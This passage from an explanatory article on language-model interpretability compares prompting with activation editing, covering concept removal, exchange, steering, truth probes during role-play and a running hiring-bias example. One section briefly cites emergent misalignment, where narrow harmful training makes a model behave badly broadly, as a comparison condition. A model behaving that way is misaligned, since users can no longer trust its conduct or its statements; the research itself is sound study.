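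| Amount by which p exceeds 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

If the score is p itself, all three edits change it, and the exchange shows that the model treats men and women differently.

A score based on the distance from 0.5 is higher for any candidate whose gender is clear. Removing the representation of gender changes the score, so the score depends on that representation. Exchanging one gender for the other doesn't change the score, because a typical man and a typical woman get the same one. A firm that tested only removal might wrongly conclude that its model favoured one gender.

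When only values above 3 count, neither removal nor exchange changes Margaret's score, because gender played no part in it. Addition still raises the score to 3, because it pushes the activation into a range where the model responds to gender, even if no real résumé reaches that range. Similarly, Lindsey's injection of "ocean" affected the reply, but this doesn't show that the model would have used the concept without the injection.

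The same formula can work for either test. Adding −3 to Margaret's projection moves it to the average for men, so this edit is an exchange. Adding 4 moves it well beyond the average for women, and the firm would have to check whether any real text produces such a value.

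## What does a prompt instruction change inside the model?

An instruction is a change to the text, but it changes the activations too. If the hiring firm adds "Ignore the candidate's gender" to the start of its prompt, attention heads can carry information from those words to every later token. We can write the result as:

change at a token = activation with the instruction − activation without it

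To attribute a change in activations to the instruction, we have to compare the same tokens in the runs with and without it. If the instruction leads the model to write a different reply, the new words also change the activations.

### "Think about aquariums"

Lindsey had Claude models copy a given sentence so that the reply stayed the same. He told them either to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while writing the sentence, or not to think about it. He then compared the activations on the copied sentence with the concept direction for that word, built as in his injection experiments. As a baseline, he used the directions for other words unrelated to the prompt.

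Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. This gap usually emerged in the second half of the layers. In most models, though, the word's representation stayed above the baseline even when the model was told not to think about it. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect to a direct instruction. The gap was much smaller or absent when the prompt contained only the statement "I often think about aquariums" or "I don't often think about aquariums", so the effect depended on more than a negative word appearing near "aquariums".

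In the older Claude 3 models, the representation of the word was still above the baseline in the final layer. In Opus 4.1, it had faded by that layer, and Lindsey concludes that it had effectively no influence on the output. If so, the instruction made the model represent a concept that it didn't use for the sentence it was writing.

### Trying not to think about something

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a similar test with the Jacobian lens. The test measured how often the target word ranked first in the lens's list while the model copied a text. The word almost never ranked first without an instruction. It ranked first more often when the prompt said "ignore X", and much more often when it said "think about X". The paper compares the result for "ignore X" to the white bear effect in people, who think about a white bear more when told not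 to.

"Don't think about X" suppressed the word less than "ignore X" did, and merely mentioning X could prime it almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. An instruction to ignore a concept tells the model to keep it out of its processing but also puts it into the prompt, and these two effects work against each other. When a model failed to suppress a concept, the lens also picked up the word "damn", which the researchers interpret as a trace of the model monitoring its own behaviour.

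Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) repeated the copying task with 25 openly available models in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* and found better suppression. Every model represented the concept more strongly when told to think about it, and most reduced it to the level seen without any instruction when told not to.

The results may differ because the studies used different models, baselines or measures. Lindsey used cosine similarity, which is the projection onto the concept direction divided by the activation's length. Kowalski and colleagues used the projection itself. In the last section's example, the activation (2, 1) had a projection of 2 onto the direction (0.6, 0.8), which gives a cosine similarity of 0.89. Suppose an instruction adds (1.6, −1.2), which is at right angles to that direction. The activation becomes (3.6, −0.2). Its projection is still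 2, but its cosine similarity falls to 0.55, as if the concept had become weaker.

In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) studied instructions not to mention a concept. They trained probes for 17 kinds of concept on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, then told the model to avoid a concept and discarded the replies that mentioned it anyway. At the last token, the probes' scores, which run from 0 to 1, were up to 0.278 higher than for prompts that never raised the concept. This difference was largest in the first few layers and then shrank. When the prompt brought up the concept without forbidding it, the scores stayed high in later layers.

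Averaging over all the tokens gave a larger difference, up to 0.632, but that average can include the words of the prohibition. Describing the forbidden concept without naming it also raised the scores, so the probes were responding to more than the word.

The replies were also closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than replies to prompts that never raised it. For example, a model told to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives might write about chopping. The surviving representation may have caused this, but the prohibition could also have influenced the reply another way. Removing the representation from the activations would help show whether it was the cause.

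In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) found that an instruction such as "do not mention X" made the forbidden word more accessible to the model immediately afterward. This rebound grew when a longer passage or one with related content followed the instruction, while repetition helped suppress the word. They traced part of the rebound to a few attention heads in the middle layers that amplified the forbidden word.

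None of these experiments quite matches the hiring case. "Aquariums" appears only in the instruction, whereas Margaret's gender is in the résumé the model has to assess. The instruction "Ignore the candidate's gender" may make the activations represent the topic of gender more strongly without changing how they represent Margaret.

The instruction could also stop the model from using Margaret's gender without weakening the representation. Suppose a later component normally multiplies the projection onto the gender direction by 0.1 and adds the result to the score for "Yes". If the instruction makes that component multiply by zero instead, a probe will still detect her gender, but it will no longer affect the verdict through this component.

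### What an instruction can reach

An activation edit can target one layer, one token and any direction. Instructions give less precise control. When Kowalski and colleagues asked models to think about a concept at an intensity from 1 to 4 out of 4, the projections in most models rose with the requested intensity. Models could also partly confine the concept to the beginning, middle or end of the sentence, most reliably the end. But no model could think about the concept at only one numbered layer when told to.

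Models also seem to need an instruction that names a concept. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, asked ten models to raise or lower a score calculated from their activations. Most scores measured properties with no obvious meaning, such as position along a random direction. The researchers made each model repeat one fixed sentence for 30 turns, showed it the score each time, and ran control sessions with random scores.

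By the end, three models scored higher when trying to raise the score than when trying to lower it. The gap was 1.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B, 1.1 points for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.4 points for Gemma-4-31B. For the other seven models, it was no more than 0.2 points in either direction. Scores for ordinary sentences span a range of just over 100 points. When the models could write their own sentences, one model moved its score by 24 points. This isn't evidence of direct control, because other models could move that model's score about as much by choosing sentences for it.

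On the other hand, an instruction can start a process that no fixed vector describes. In one of the workspace experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. At a token in the middle of "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones. A researcher could add the direction for "seven", but would have to calculate the answer first.

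### Playing a character

A prompt can also tell a model to adopt a set of beliefs. For example, a model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 will deny knowing about DNA. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether such role-play changes how the activations represent truth or only changes the model's output.

They chose ten historical figures and five typical characters from past eras. For each one they wrote false statements that the character would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light, and false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. They trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones and set its scale so that 0 was the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They then measured how far different methods moved the statements that the character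 would have believed:

- a prompt describing the character
- up to 32 question-and-answer pairs about the character's life, placed in the prompt
- further training on 300 answers written in character
- Open Character Training, which trains the model on a written account of the character's voice and worldview, and then on descriptions of itself in character

For comparison, they tested models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in a much wider range of situations.

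With only the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character every time. Yet the prompt, the question-and-answer pairs and the training on in-character answers all changed what the model said with little change in the truth probe. The other two kinds of training moved it further. The researchers also put a false claim in the model's mouth and asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama after training:

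| Training | Shift in truth probe | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

In the last row, the shift is for falsehoods about historical atrocities and the people who committed them, while the percentages cover a wider set of statements.

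For all 15 characters, the role-play prompt raised the probe's scores for false statements the character would have believed, relative to false statements the character would have rejected. So the activations distinguished between the two sets of falsehoods according to who was supposed to be speaking, but the probe did not score the character's beliefs like true statements.

### Does a truth probe measure belief?

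We can conclude that a role-playing model doesn't believe what it says only if we assume that the probe measures belief. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for probe scores and behaviour together. They acknowledge that the probe may measure something related, such as how coherent a statement is or how likely it is to appear in text.

Their own figures give some reason to suspect this. After the model was trained on in-character answers, falsehoods the character would have believed scored 0.43 on average. Training had raised their scores by only 0.05, so they started at about 0.38, more than a third of the way from false to true. These statements are as false as the ones used to set the zero point, but people once wrote them down as facts, so a probe that partly measured how familiar a claim sounds would give them higher scores. Such a probe might also miss a real change in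 belief, because role-play doesn't change how often a claim appeared in the training data.

The behavioural tests don't fully agree with the probe either. Models with Open Character Training defended their claims slightly more often than those with emergent misalignment, although the probe's readings had moved less than half as far. This may be because the statements differed. But a model could also learn to defend a claim as part of playing a character, without changing its representation of whether the claim is true.

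The probe also reads the activations while the model processes a statement from the user, rather than while it asserts the statement in character. This is a smaller concern because the researchers got similar results when they put the statement in the model's own turn.

A direct test would edit the truth representation during role-play and check whether the model's answers changed. Sturgeon and colleagues cite earlier work in which pushing activations along a truth direction made models more truthful, so such directions can affect what a model says. Their experiments didn't include this edit, so the results show how much the information readable from the activations changed, but not whether the model relied on it while role-playing.

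### Large changes at some tokens

Steering usually adds the same vector to the model's activations at every token. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) tested whether a prompt instruction has a similar effect. They generated a reply with an instruction in the prompt, for example to be sycophantic. Then they ran the model on that same reply with and without the instruction and subtracted one set of activations from the other.

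Steering with a constant vector would reproduce these differences only if they had the same direction and size at every token. But in Llama 3.2 3B, the instruction changed the activations a lot at some tokens and barely at others. Kowalski and colleagues found similar variation in the copying task, where "think about X" had its strongest effect on punctuation and words such as "the". They suggest that copying these tokens takes up less of the activation, which leaves room for the extra concept.

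Heyman and Vandeputte kept the single direction but let the strength depend on the token:

h′ = h + α × max(0, h·w + b) × z

Here z is the steering direction, α sets the overall strength, and w and b are learned from examples of successful prompting. If α = 1 and h·w + b is 1.8 at one token and −0.7 at the next, the first token gets 1.8 times z and the second gets nothing, whereas constant steering would add the same amount to both. This approach worked better than existing steering methods on three benchmarks and compared well with prompting on two of them. But a single direction with varying strength is an approximation, and the researchers found that it didn't suit every instruction.

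Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, show that adding a single vector to a model's activations doesn't capture everything a prompt changes. They gave models the same texts with different questions, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" They then tried increasingly complex mathematical rules to find one that would turn the activations for the first question into those for the second.

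Adding the same vector to every text's activation, or rotating all the activations together, leaves the distances between the texts unchanged. Changing the question can do what these operations can't, which is change which texts are close together. Suppose the activations have one number for topic and one for emotion. A happy story about work is at (3, 1), a sad story about work at (3, −1) and a happy story about travel at (−3, 1). The two work stories are 2 apart and the two happy stories are 6 apart. If asking about emotion divides the first number by three and triples the second, the stories move to (1, 3), (1, −3) and (−1, 3). Now the happy stories are 2 apart and the work stories are 6 apart.

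In the real models, shifts and rotations accounted for much of the change in the activations. When the researchers put the transformed activations back into the model at one layer, the answers became more like those to the new question. But shifts and rotations didn't reproduce the new grouping of the texts. The simplest rule that nearly reproduced it was an affine map, which can stretch the activations by different amounts in different directions and mix dimensions before shifting them. A constant vector can therefore capture much of what an instruction does but still miss how it reorganises the information needed for the answer.

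### Prompting and steering as changes in belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that prompts and activation edits both change how strongly a model believes that a concept applies, for example that it should answer as a narcissist would.

The theory comes from Bayes' rule, which says how to update a belief after seeing evidence:

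log-odds after the evidence = log-odds before it + strength of the evidence

Examples in the prompt supply evidence, while steering changes the starting log-odds. Each further example counts for less than the one before. If m is the steering strength and N the number of examples, we can write:

log-odds = b + a·m + c·Nᵏ

The values of b, a, c and k depend on the model and the concept, and k is less than 1. Suppose b = −4, a = 1, c = 0.5 and k = 0.5. Without steering, 16 examples give log-odds of −4 + 0 + 2 = −2, a probability of about 0.12. Reaching 0.50 takes 64 examples without steering, but only 16 with steering of strength 2. Probability changes fastest around 0.50, so a small change in steering or the number of examples near that point can suddenly change the model's behaviour.

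Bigelow and colleagues tested this with yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. They gave the model up to 128 example answers from a particular personality, and steered with the difference in means. They fitted the formula to some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's probabilities at others. For Llama 3.1 8B, these predictions correlated at 0.98 with the actual probabilities, averaged over five personalities.

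This is strong evidence that the two methods' effects on these answers combine in a simple way, but it doesn't show that the methods change the activations in the same way. Raising the log-odds by 2 could involve a large change at a few tokens or a small one at all of them, and the formula would fit equally well. The theory is therefore compatible with the uneven effects that Heyman and Vandeputte measured, and they describe their own account as complementary to it. Bigelow and colleagues tested examples in the prompt, which may work differently from an instruction such as "ignore gender".

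"Belief" means something different here than in the role-play experiments. Bigelow and colleagues infer it from the model's answers, so a model that reliably answers as a narcissist counts as believing in that persona. Sturgeon and colleagues would also check the truth probe, whose reading might hardly have changed. We can use a change in belief inferred from answers to predict how the model will answer similar questions, but not to identify which internal representation produced the answers.

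### Which method controls a model better?

Engineers who only want to control a model's output can compare the methods by their results. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on two small Gemma models, with sets of 500 concepts. Each method had to make the model include a concept in its reply to an ordinary request. Another language model graded the reply from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it answered the request and how fluent it was.

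The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a zero in any grade makes the overall score zero. This penalises steering that forces a concept into the text but makes the text less readable.

Prompting steered the model best, followed by further training. Among the methods that edit activations, only one was competitive with these two, and it learned its direction from examples. Sparse autoencoders did worse than the simple difference in means. The ranking changed when the task was to detect whether a text contained a concept, and difference in means was then among the best methods.

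Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, made a similar comparison with more specific targets. At the broadest level, a model might have to express autonomy. At the next, it had to do so by presenting decisions as its own, and at the most specific level it had to include the term "self-authored". They used grades from 0 to 4 and again took the harmonic mean. Gemma 2 9B scored as follows, averaged over language style, personality and sentiment:

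| Method | Overall | Broadest level | Most specific level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with three examples | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.12 |
| Prompt without examples | 3.10 | 2.96 | 3.12 |
| Steering with a trained vector | 2.56 | 2.94 → 3.02 | 1.72 → 1.92 |

Where a cell in the last row has two figures, the first is the average Xu and colleagues state in their discussion, and the second is the average of their scores for the three areas. By either figure, the trained vector roughly matched prompting on broad targets and scored well below it on specific ones. Steering with the difference in means scored 1.98 overall and almost zero at the most specific level, where it rarely produced the required words. Without steering, the model scored 0.81.

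An activation method beat both kinds of prompt in three of the 27 combinations tested, which covered three models, three areas and three levels. The clearest case was language style at the broadest level, where the difference in means scored 2.98 on Gemma and the better prompt scored 2.72. When judged only on how strongly the replies expressed the concept, activation methods did best in four of Gemma's six combinations at the two broader levels. They often scored lower overall because their replies were less fluent or answered the request less well.

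### Why better control is not a better test

These contests measure how well a method can make a concept appear in the output, whereas a test of reliance checks whether the concept was already affecting the output before anyone intervened. If the firm added "Strongly prefer women" to its prompt and Margaret's probability of "Yes" rose from 0.62 to 0.95, this would show that the model can use gender when told to, but not that gender had contributed to the original 0.62.

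An instruction lets the model draw on everything it has learned about a concept and change its tone, vocabulary and reasoning together. This makes prompting good for control but less useful as a test. The graders reward these changes if the reply is fluent and relevant, but if the firm wants to know whether gender alone affected a verdict, each additional change is a possible confound. A narrow edit that shifts the verdict by 0.03 could be better evidence of gender's effect than an instruction that shifts it by 0.30.

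A steering method can give better control without more closely matching what the model normally does. Heyman and Vandeputte trained some of their steering methods to reproduce the activations that prompting causes, and others only to make the prompted reply more likely. The latter methods, which ignored the intermediate activations, could give better control when the assumptions about prompting were poor approximations.

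When an edit doesn't change the hiring verdict, it matters whether the edit changed the model's representation of gender. The firm could first check whether the edit changes the model's answer to "Is the candidate a man or a woman?" If it doesn't, the verdict may be unchanged only because the edit failed to change that representation.

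## What have removing and exchanging concepts shown?

Other researchers had found that simple probes could detect a lot of grammatical information in BERT's activations. In 2020, Elazar and colleagues removed such information to test how much of it BERT used to predict words. They called the method amnesic probing.

### Removing grammar from BERT

The researchers chose six properties of a word: its grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence, its part of speech using 45 categories, its part of speech using 12 categories, whether it belongs to a name, whether it starts a phrase, and whether it ends one. For each property, they trained a probe on BERT's final activations, then removed the property by iterative nullspace projection. They passed the edited activations to the part of BERT that chooses a word and counted how often it chose correctly. Before any edit, it was right about 94%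 of the time, because in this version of the test BERT could see the word it had to produce.

Almost any large edit makes a model worse, so the experiment needed two controls. In the first, the researchers removed as many random directions as the original edit had removed. If that did as much damage, they had no evidence that BERT used the property. In the second, they attached a short vector giving the correct label, such as "noun", to each edited activation and retrained the part of the model that predicts words. If the accuracy came back, losing the label was enough to explain the damage; otherwise, the edit had removed something else too.

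The last three columns give BERT's accuracy at choosing the word:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Random directions removed | Property removed | Label given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% | 73.8% |
| Part of speech (detailed) | 89.5% | 56.5% | 12.3% | 92.7% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% | 97.3% |
| Name | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% | 96.1% |
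| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 97.0% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 93.9% | 94.3% | 96.9% |

The clearest result is for coarse parts of speech. Removing them lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 percentage points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by about 4. The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker because the method removed 738 directions from vectors of only 768 numbers. Removing that many random directions also left BERT almost unable to work, and giving back the label alone didn't repair the damage.

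Removing phrase boundaries did not worsen BERT's predictions when the word was visible, perhaps because BERT had finished using the boundaries in an earlier layer. When the researchers hid the word, so that BERT had to predict it from context, the same removal lowered its score by 0.8 to 1.5 points.

Elazar and colleagues also compared the probes' accuracy with the damage from removal across all six properties, and found almost no correlation (0.085, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched). That figure depends on how the probes are scored. For example, most words aren't part of a name, so a name probe that always gave the most common label would be right 86.1% of the time. If we instead score each probe by its improvement over always guessing the most common label, the correlation rises to about 0.77. Six properties are too few to establish either correlation. The phrase-boundary result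 is better evidence that BERT can carry information without using it at that point.

### A more precise removal

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 for grammatical relations and both versions of parts of speech. They compared the iterative method with two that remove far fewer directions, the projection based on group means and LEACE. Each cell shows BERT's accuracy after removing the property, then after removing the same number of random directions:

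| Property | Iterative method | Group means | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Part of speech (detailed) | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With the iterative method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those two results were inconclusive under the test's rule. One of these properties, detailed parts of speech, had passed the test in 2020. This time the method needed 765 projections, up from 585, which made random removal far more destructive.

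The newer methods passed the random-removal control for all three properties, and giving back the labels restored accuracy to almost 97%. BERT seems to use this information, but much less than it had appeared to in 2020. Removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 87 points then, compared with 15 using group means and 7 using LEACE. Grammatical relations had also looked most important, whereas detailed parts of speech ranked first with both newer methods. The losses may be smaller partly because some information survived in a form that linear methods don't remove.

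Removing a property can also affect some kinds of word much more than others, which an average doesn't show. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech using group means, BERT's accuracy fell by 68 points on determiners such as "the" and 50 points on pronouns, but by only 5 on nouns and not at all on verbs.

### Generous and selfish features

To find out what BERT would have done if its activations had represented a noun as a verb, researchers would have to exchange one part of speech for another in those activations, not just remove the information about parts of speech.

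Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger, in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B $100 and told it that it was either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. On average, the model gave away 49.1% when told it was generous, 22.1% when told it was selfish, and 46.4% when the prompt contained neither word.

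They then looked for sparse autoencoder features whose activations differed between the two prompts just before the model answered. They kept the features that differed in the same direction across nine pairs of prompts with different sums and wordings, and from these selected the 2,048 (0.024% of all features) with the largest differences.

To find out what these features did elsewhere, they ran the model on 90 questions that call for a quick judgement, such as whether a film review is positive, and 90 that need several steps, such as school maths problems. They scored each feature as:

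D = (multi-step questions − quick questions) / (multi-step questions + quick questions)

Each term in the score counts the questions on which the feature was active. A feature active on 40 multi-step questions and 10 quick ones would score (40 − 10)/(40 + 10) = 0.6. The researchers dropped features that were rarely active, then called the lowest-scoring third "System 1" (327 features) and the highest-scoring third "System 2" (328), after psychology's names for intuitive and deliberate thinking.

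In the main test, they patched the values of chosen features from the generous prompt into the selfish run, and vice versa. Patching all 2,048 features moved the gifts strongly towards those of the other prompt. Patching only the 655 classified features had nearly the same effect, while patching the other 1,393 had little effect. Most of the effect came from the System 2 group. Replacing the values of those 328 features in the generous run with values from the selfish run lowered the gift by 10.3 percentage points, 38% of the gap between the two prompts. Patching the System 1 features lowered it by 1.0 point, and patching an equally large random sample of unclassified features lowered it by 0.6.

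So a small share of the features accounted for much of the effect of a one-word instruction. The test doesn't show whether those features contributed to the 46.4% that the model gave without an instruction. Zhang and colleagues changed the model's gifts under that neutral prompt by steering it, but they would have needed to remove the features under the same prompt to answer this question.

### Do the features represent altruism?

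Zhang and colleagues named the features partly by the words each one promotes. They counted a feature as "self-interested" if any of its ten most promoted tokens was on a list that included "zero", "0", "small" and "cannot", and as "fairness" if one was on a list that included "split", "half" and "50". But the model's answer in this game is a number, often 0 for a selfish answer and 50 for a fair one, so a feature that promotes "0" might represent either selfishness or the answer the model is about to give. One of their examples from the System 2 group promotes "zero", "0" and "Zero", and another promotes "split", "50" and "Split". Patching such features could transfer the answer itself from one run to the other. The System 2 label has a similar problem, because a feature active on maths problems may have more to do with numbers than with deliberation.

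To test whether the features simply raise or lower any number, the researchers combined the features' differences into a steering vector and used it on three numerical puzzles that involve no sharing. The vector hardly changed the answers to these puzzles, but it did change behaviour in other economic games. In one game, the model could send money to a partner who might return some. It sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% when steered towards generosity and 2.8% when steered towards selfishness. The features' effect is therefore more specific than raising or lowering any number.

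Another result fits altruism less well. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, which leaves both with nothing. Steering the model in the generous direction raised the smallest offer it would accept. A preference for equal splits would explain this better than generosity, which gives a player no reason to demand more. A simple push towards "50" would also have this effect.

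In every dictator prompt, the model had to state how much the other player would receive, so a selfish answer was always a low number. A better test would have the model state how much it would keep. Steering in the selfish direction should raise that number if the features represent selfishness, but lower it if they mainly make "0" more likely. Zhang and colleagues call their labels descriptive and say that they don't establish human-like processes in the model. The experiment supports the claim that these features causally affect the model's allocations, but altruism is only one of several things they might represent.

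### Exchanging a spider for an ant

The name is less of a problem when exchanging one concept for another should produce one specific answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports such a test, using the Jacobian lens to find and exchange concepts. The model had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. It answered "8", and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers exchanged "spider" for "ant", the model answered "6".

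The researchers repeated this with 50 prompts that each needed an unstated intermediate step, replacing the concept for that step with a random one from the same category. The answer implied by the replacement became the model's top-ranked answer in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. An edit that merely damaged the model would rarely produce the specific wrong answer they had predicted.

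Exchanging the animals could have changed the answer directly, without a second step, if the direction for "ant" already contained some of the direction for "6". To check, the researchers also exchanged the answers themselves, "8" for "6", and compared the layers at which the two edits worked. Exchanging the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model used the animal before it computed the number of legs.

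They also tested whether the directions found by the lens matter more than the rest of the representation. For each intermediate concept, such as China, they built a difference-in-means direction from prompts that implied the concept in different ways, without using the lens. They then split this direction into a part made of up to 25 lens vectors, which held only about 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Over 90 prompts, the predicted answer came first in this share of trials:

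| What the researchers exchanged | Success |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| The part of the direction made of lens vectors | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part held at its original value | 6% |

The last row explains most of the 28%. Later layers seem to have used the remainder to rebuild the lens part, and once the researchers prevented this, the remainder had little effect. A method that looks for the directions with the most variance could therefore focus on a part of the representation that hardly affects the answer.

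### One exchange for several questions

A model might represent France separately for each kind of question about it. The researchers tested this by making the same edit to the model's activations, replacing France with China, for prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The model gave the answer for China each time.

Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, exchanging concepts produced the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials (40%). Exchanges worked best for countries and badly for number words, and most failures occurred where the original concept was already weak in the lens. Either the model handles small numbers in another way, or the lens vectors for number words don't match the directions the model uses.

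Doubling the strength of the edit raised the successes to 101, but a doubled edit is no longer an exchange. If an activation contains 3 units of France and 1 of China, an exchange leaves 1 and 3, while the doubled edit leaves −1 and 5. Some of the extra successes may show only that the model responds to an unusually strong representation of China.

Exchanging a concept changed Sonnet 4.5's output on some tasks but not others. The researchers gave the model eight passages and edited its activations to replace each passage's language with another, such as Spanish with French. When asked which language the Spanish passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. The lens had shown the word "Spanish"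 about equally often in all these tasks, so the researchers couldn't tell from the lens alone which tasks relied on the concept.

The paper concludes that the model continues text by an automatic process that doesn't depend on the representations found by the lens. However, the researchers made this exchange only at the question's tokens. The passage's tokens still represented Spanish, and the model could have used those to continue the passage.

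Another test avoids this problem by editing every token. The model had to continue text with line breaks at a regular width, which requires some record of how long each line is. The lens showed no numbers, and an edit that changed any count in the forties to one in the sixties didn't affect where the model broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same edit changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of that number, the edit changed the answer from F to S. During the continuation there was little for the edit to exchange, so the model must have stored the length in a form that the lens doesn't pick up. It used the form that the lens does pick up only when a question called for the number.

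### Which abilities survived

The researchers also suppressed these representations more generally by removing the ten most active lens vectors at each token, over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was most likely to say next. In the strongest version of this test, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero, while its predictions for ordinary text changed much less.

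They tried this on 14 tasks. Even the heaviest suppression barely affected five of them: answering multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, judging sentiment and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. On seven others, Sonnet did much worse than an unedited Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. These were decoding a cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, answering questions with an intermediate step, translating and writing sonnets. The remaining two tasks used the same maths problems, with and without written working. Suppression reduced performance much less when the model could write out the steps, perhaps because it then had less to hold in its activations.

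The researchers take this as evidence that the model needs these representations for flexible reasoning but not for routine processing. However, the five tasks the model could still do involved choosing from given options or copying from the text, while most of those it did worse on required it to produce new words. Suppression may have harmed translations and sonnets partly by removing words the model would have needed a little later, because the researchers spared only the lens vectors for the most likely next words. This explanation works less well for the questions with an intermediate step, because their answers are short and the exchanges had already shown that the unstated concept matters.

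### Objections and a partial replication

Anthropic, which produced the paper, invited outside researchers to comment on it. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) were mostly impressed but raised several objections. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, also tried to replicate the results on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B.

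Some of the exchanges worked, including those between languages. For questions with an intermediate step, exchanging the intermediate concept had some effect, but exchanging the answer always worked better. Nanda suggests that his questions were too easy. The directions for France and Paris may share a general "Frenchness", and the model could combine this with "capital city" to get Paris without first working out the country. Exchanging France for another country would then change the answer even though the model had never used France as a step. He doesn't think this explains the results for Claude, because in the Anthropic researchers' follow-up experiments, exchanging the intermediate concept worked better than exchanging the answer at the relevant layers. His team also failed to replicate the results on poetry and arithmetic, and he says this could be due to mistakes in the experiment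 or a weaker model.

Nanda is nevertheless convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives approximate access to it. He expects errors in the lens to matter more for edits than for reading, because removing a lens vector removes only part of the concept.

In their part of the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long question whether the representations form a single system. The lens selects directions because they influence the model's later output, so we should expect them to have wide effects inside the model even if they have little else in common. The representations used for arithmetic and for creative writing, for instance, might work by separate mechanisms. The four accept that the model has a privileged set of representations, but want more evidence that shared mechanisms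 control what enters the set and what the set affects. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't explain how information enters the set.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory of consciousness inspired the paper, asked whether a concept enters this set gradually or all at once. The researchers responded by blending the input vectors for two countries in one sentence. In the early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they switched sharply to one country or the other. Exchanges are therefore easier to interpret at those layers, because the activations usually represent a single value for the edit to replace.

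### Needed, decisive or shared

If the hiring firm removed gender from the activations and the verdicts on its candidates changed more than they did after a random removal of the same size, it could say that the verdicts depended, on average, on the representation of gender at the layers it edited. This claim relies heavily on the random control, because the firm can predict only that removing gender will change something. The random control overturned two of the three iterative results for BERT.

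To claim that the value of gender decided Margaret's verdict, the firm would have to exchange "woman" for "man" and see the verdict change as predicted. This is a weaker test than the spider exchange, because damage to the model could flip a yes-or-no verdict by accident but was unlikely to produce "6". The firm would therefore need to test many candidates and make exchanges in both directions, as in the dictator game. Success still wouldn't show that the model needed the concept. Even if a model answers "6" when "spider" is exchanged for "ant", it might still answer "8" when "spider" is removed, by associating "spins webs" directly with "8".

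The firm could also make the same exchange while asking for the candidate's pronoun, her title and the interview verdict. If all three changed to match the new value, the model would be using one representation for all three tasks. If the pronoun and title changed but the verdict didn't, the firm would know that the exchange had worked and that the verdict didn't depend on the part exchanged.

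## What happened when both methods were tried on the same hiring decisions?

In June 2025, Karvonen and Marks compared anti-bias prompts with an activation edit in a test much like the hiring firm's. They took 111 real résumés from people in information technology and made four versions of each, changing only the name, pronouns and email address to suggest a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman. They then asked models whether to interview each candidate, Yes or No, and compared the groups' interview rates.

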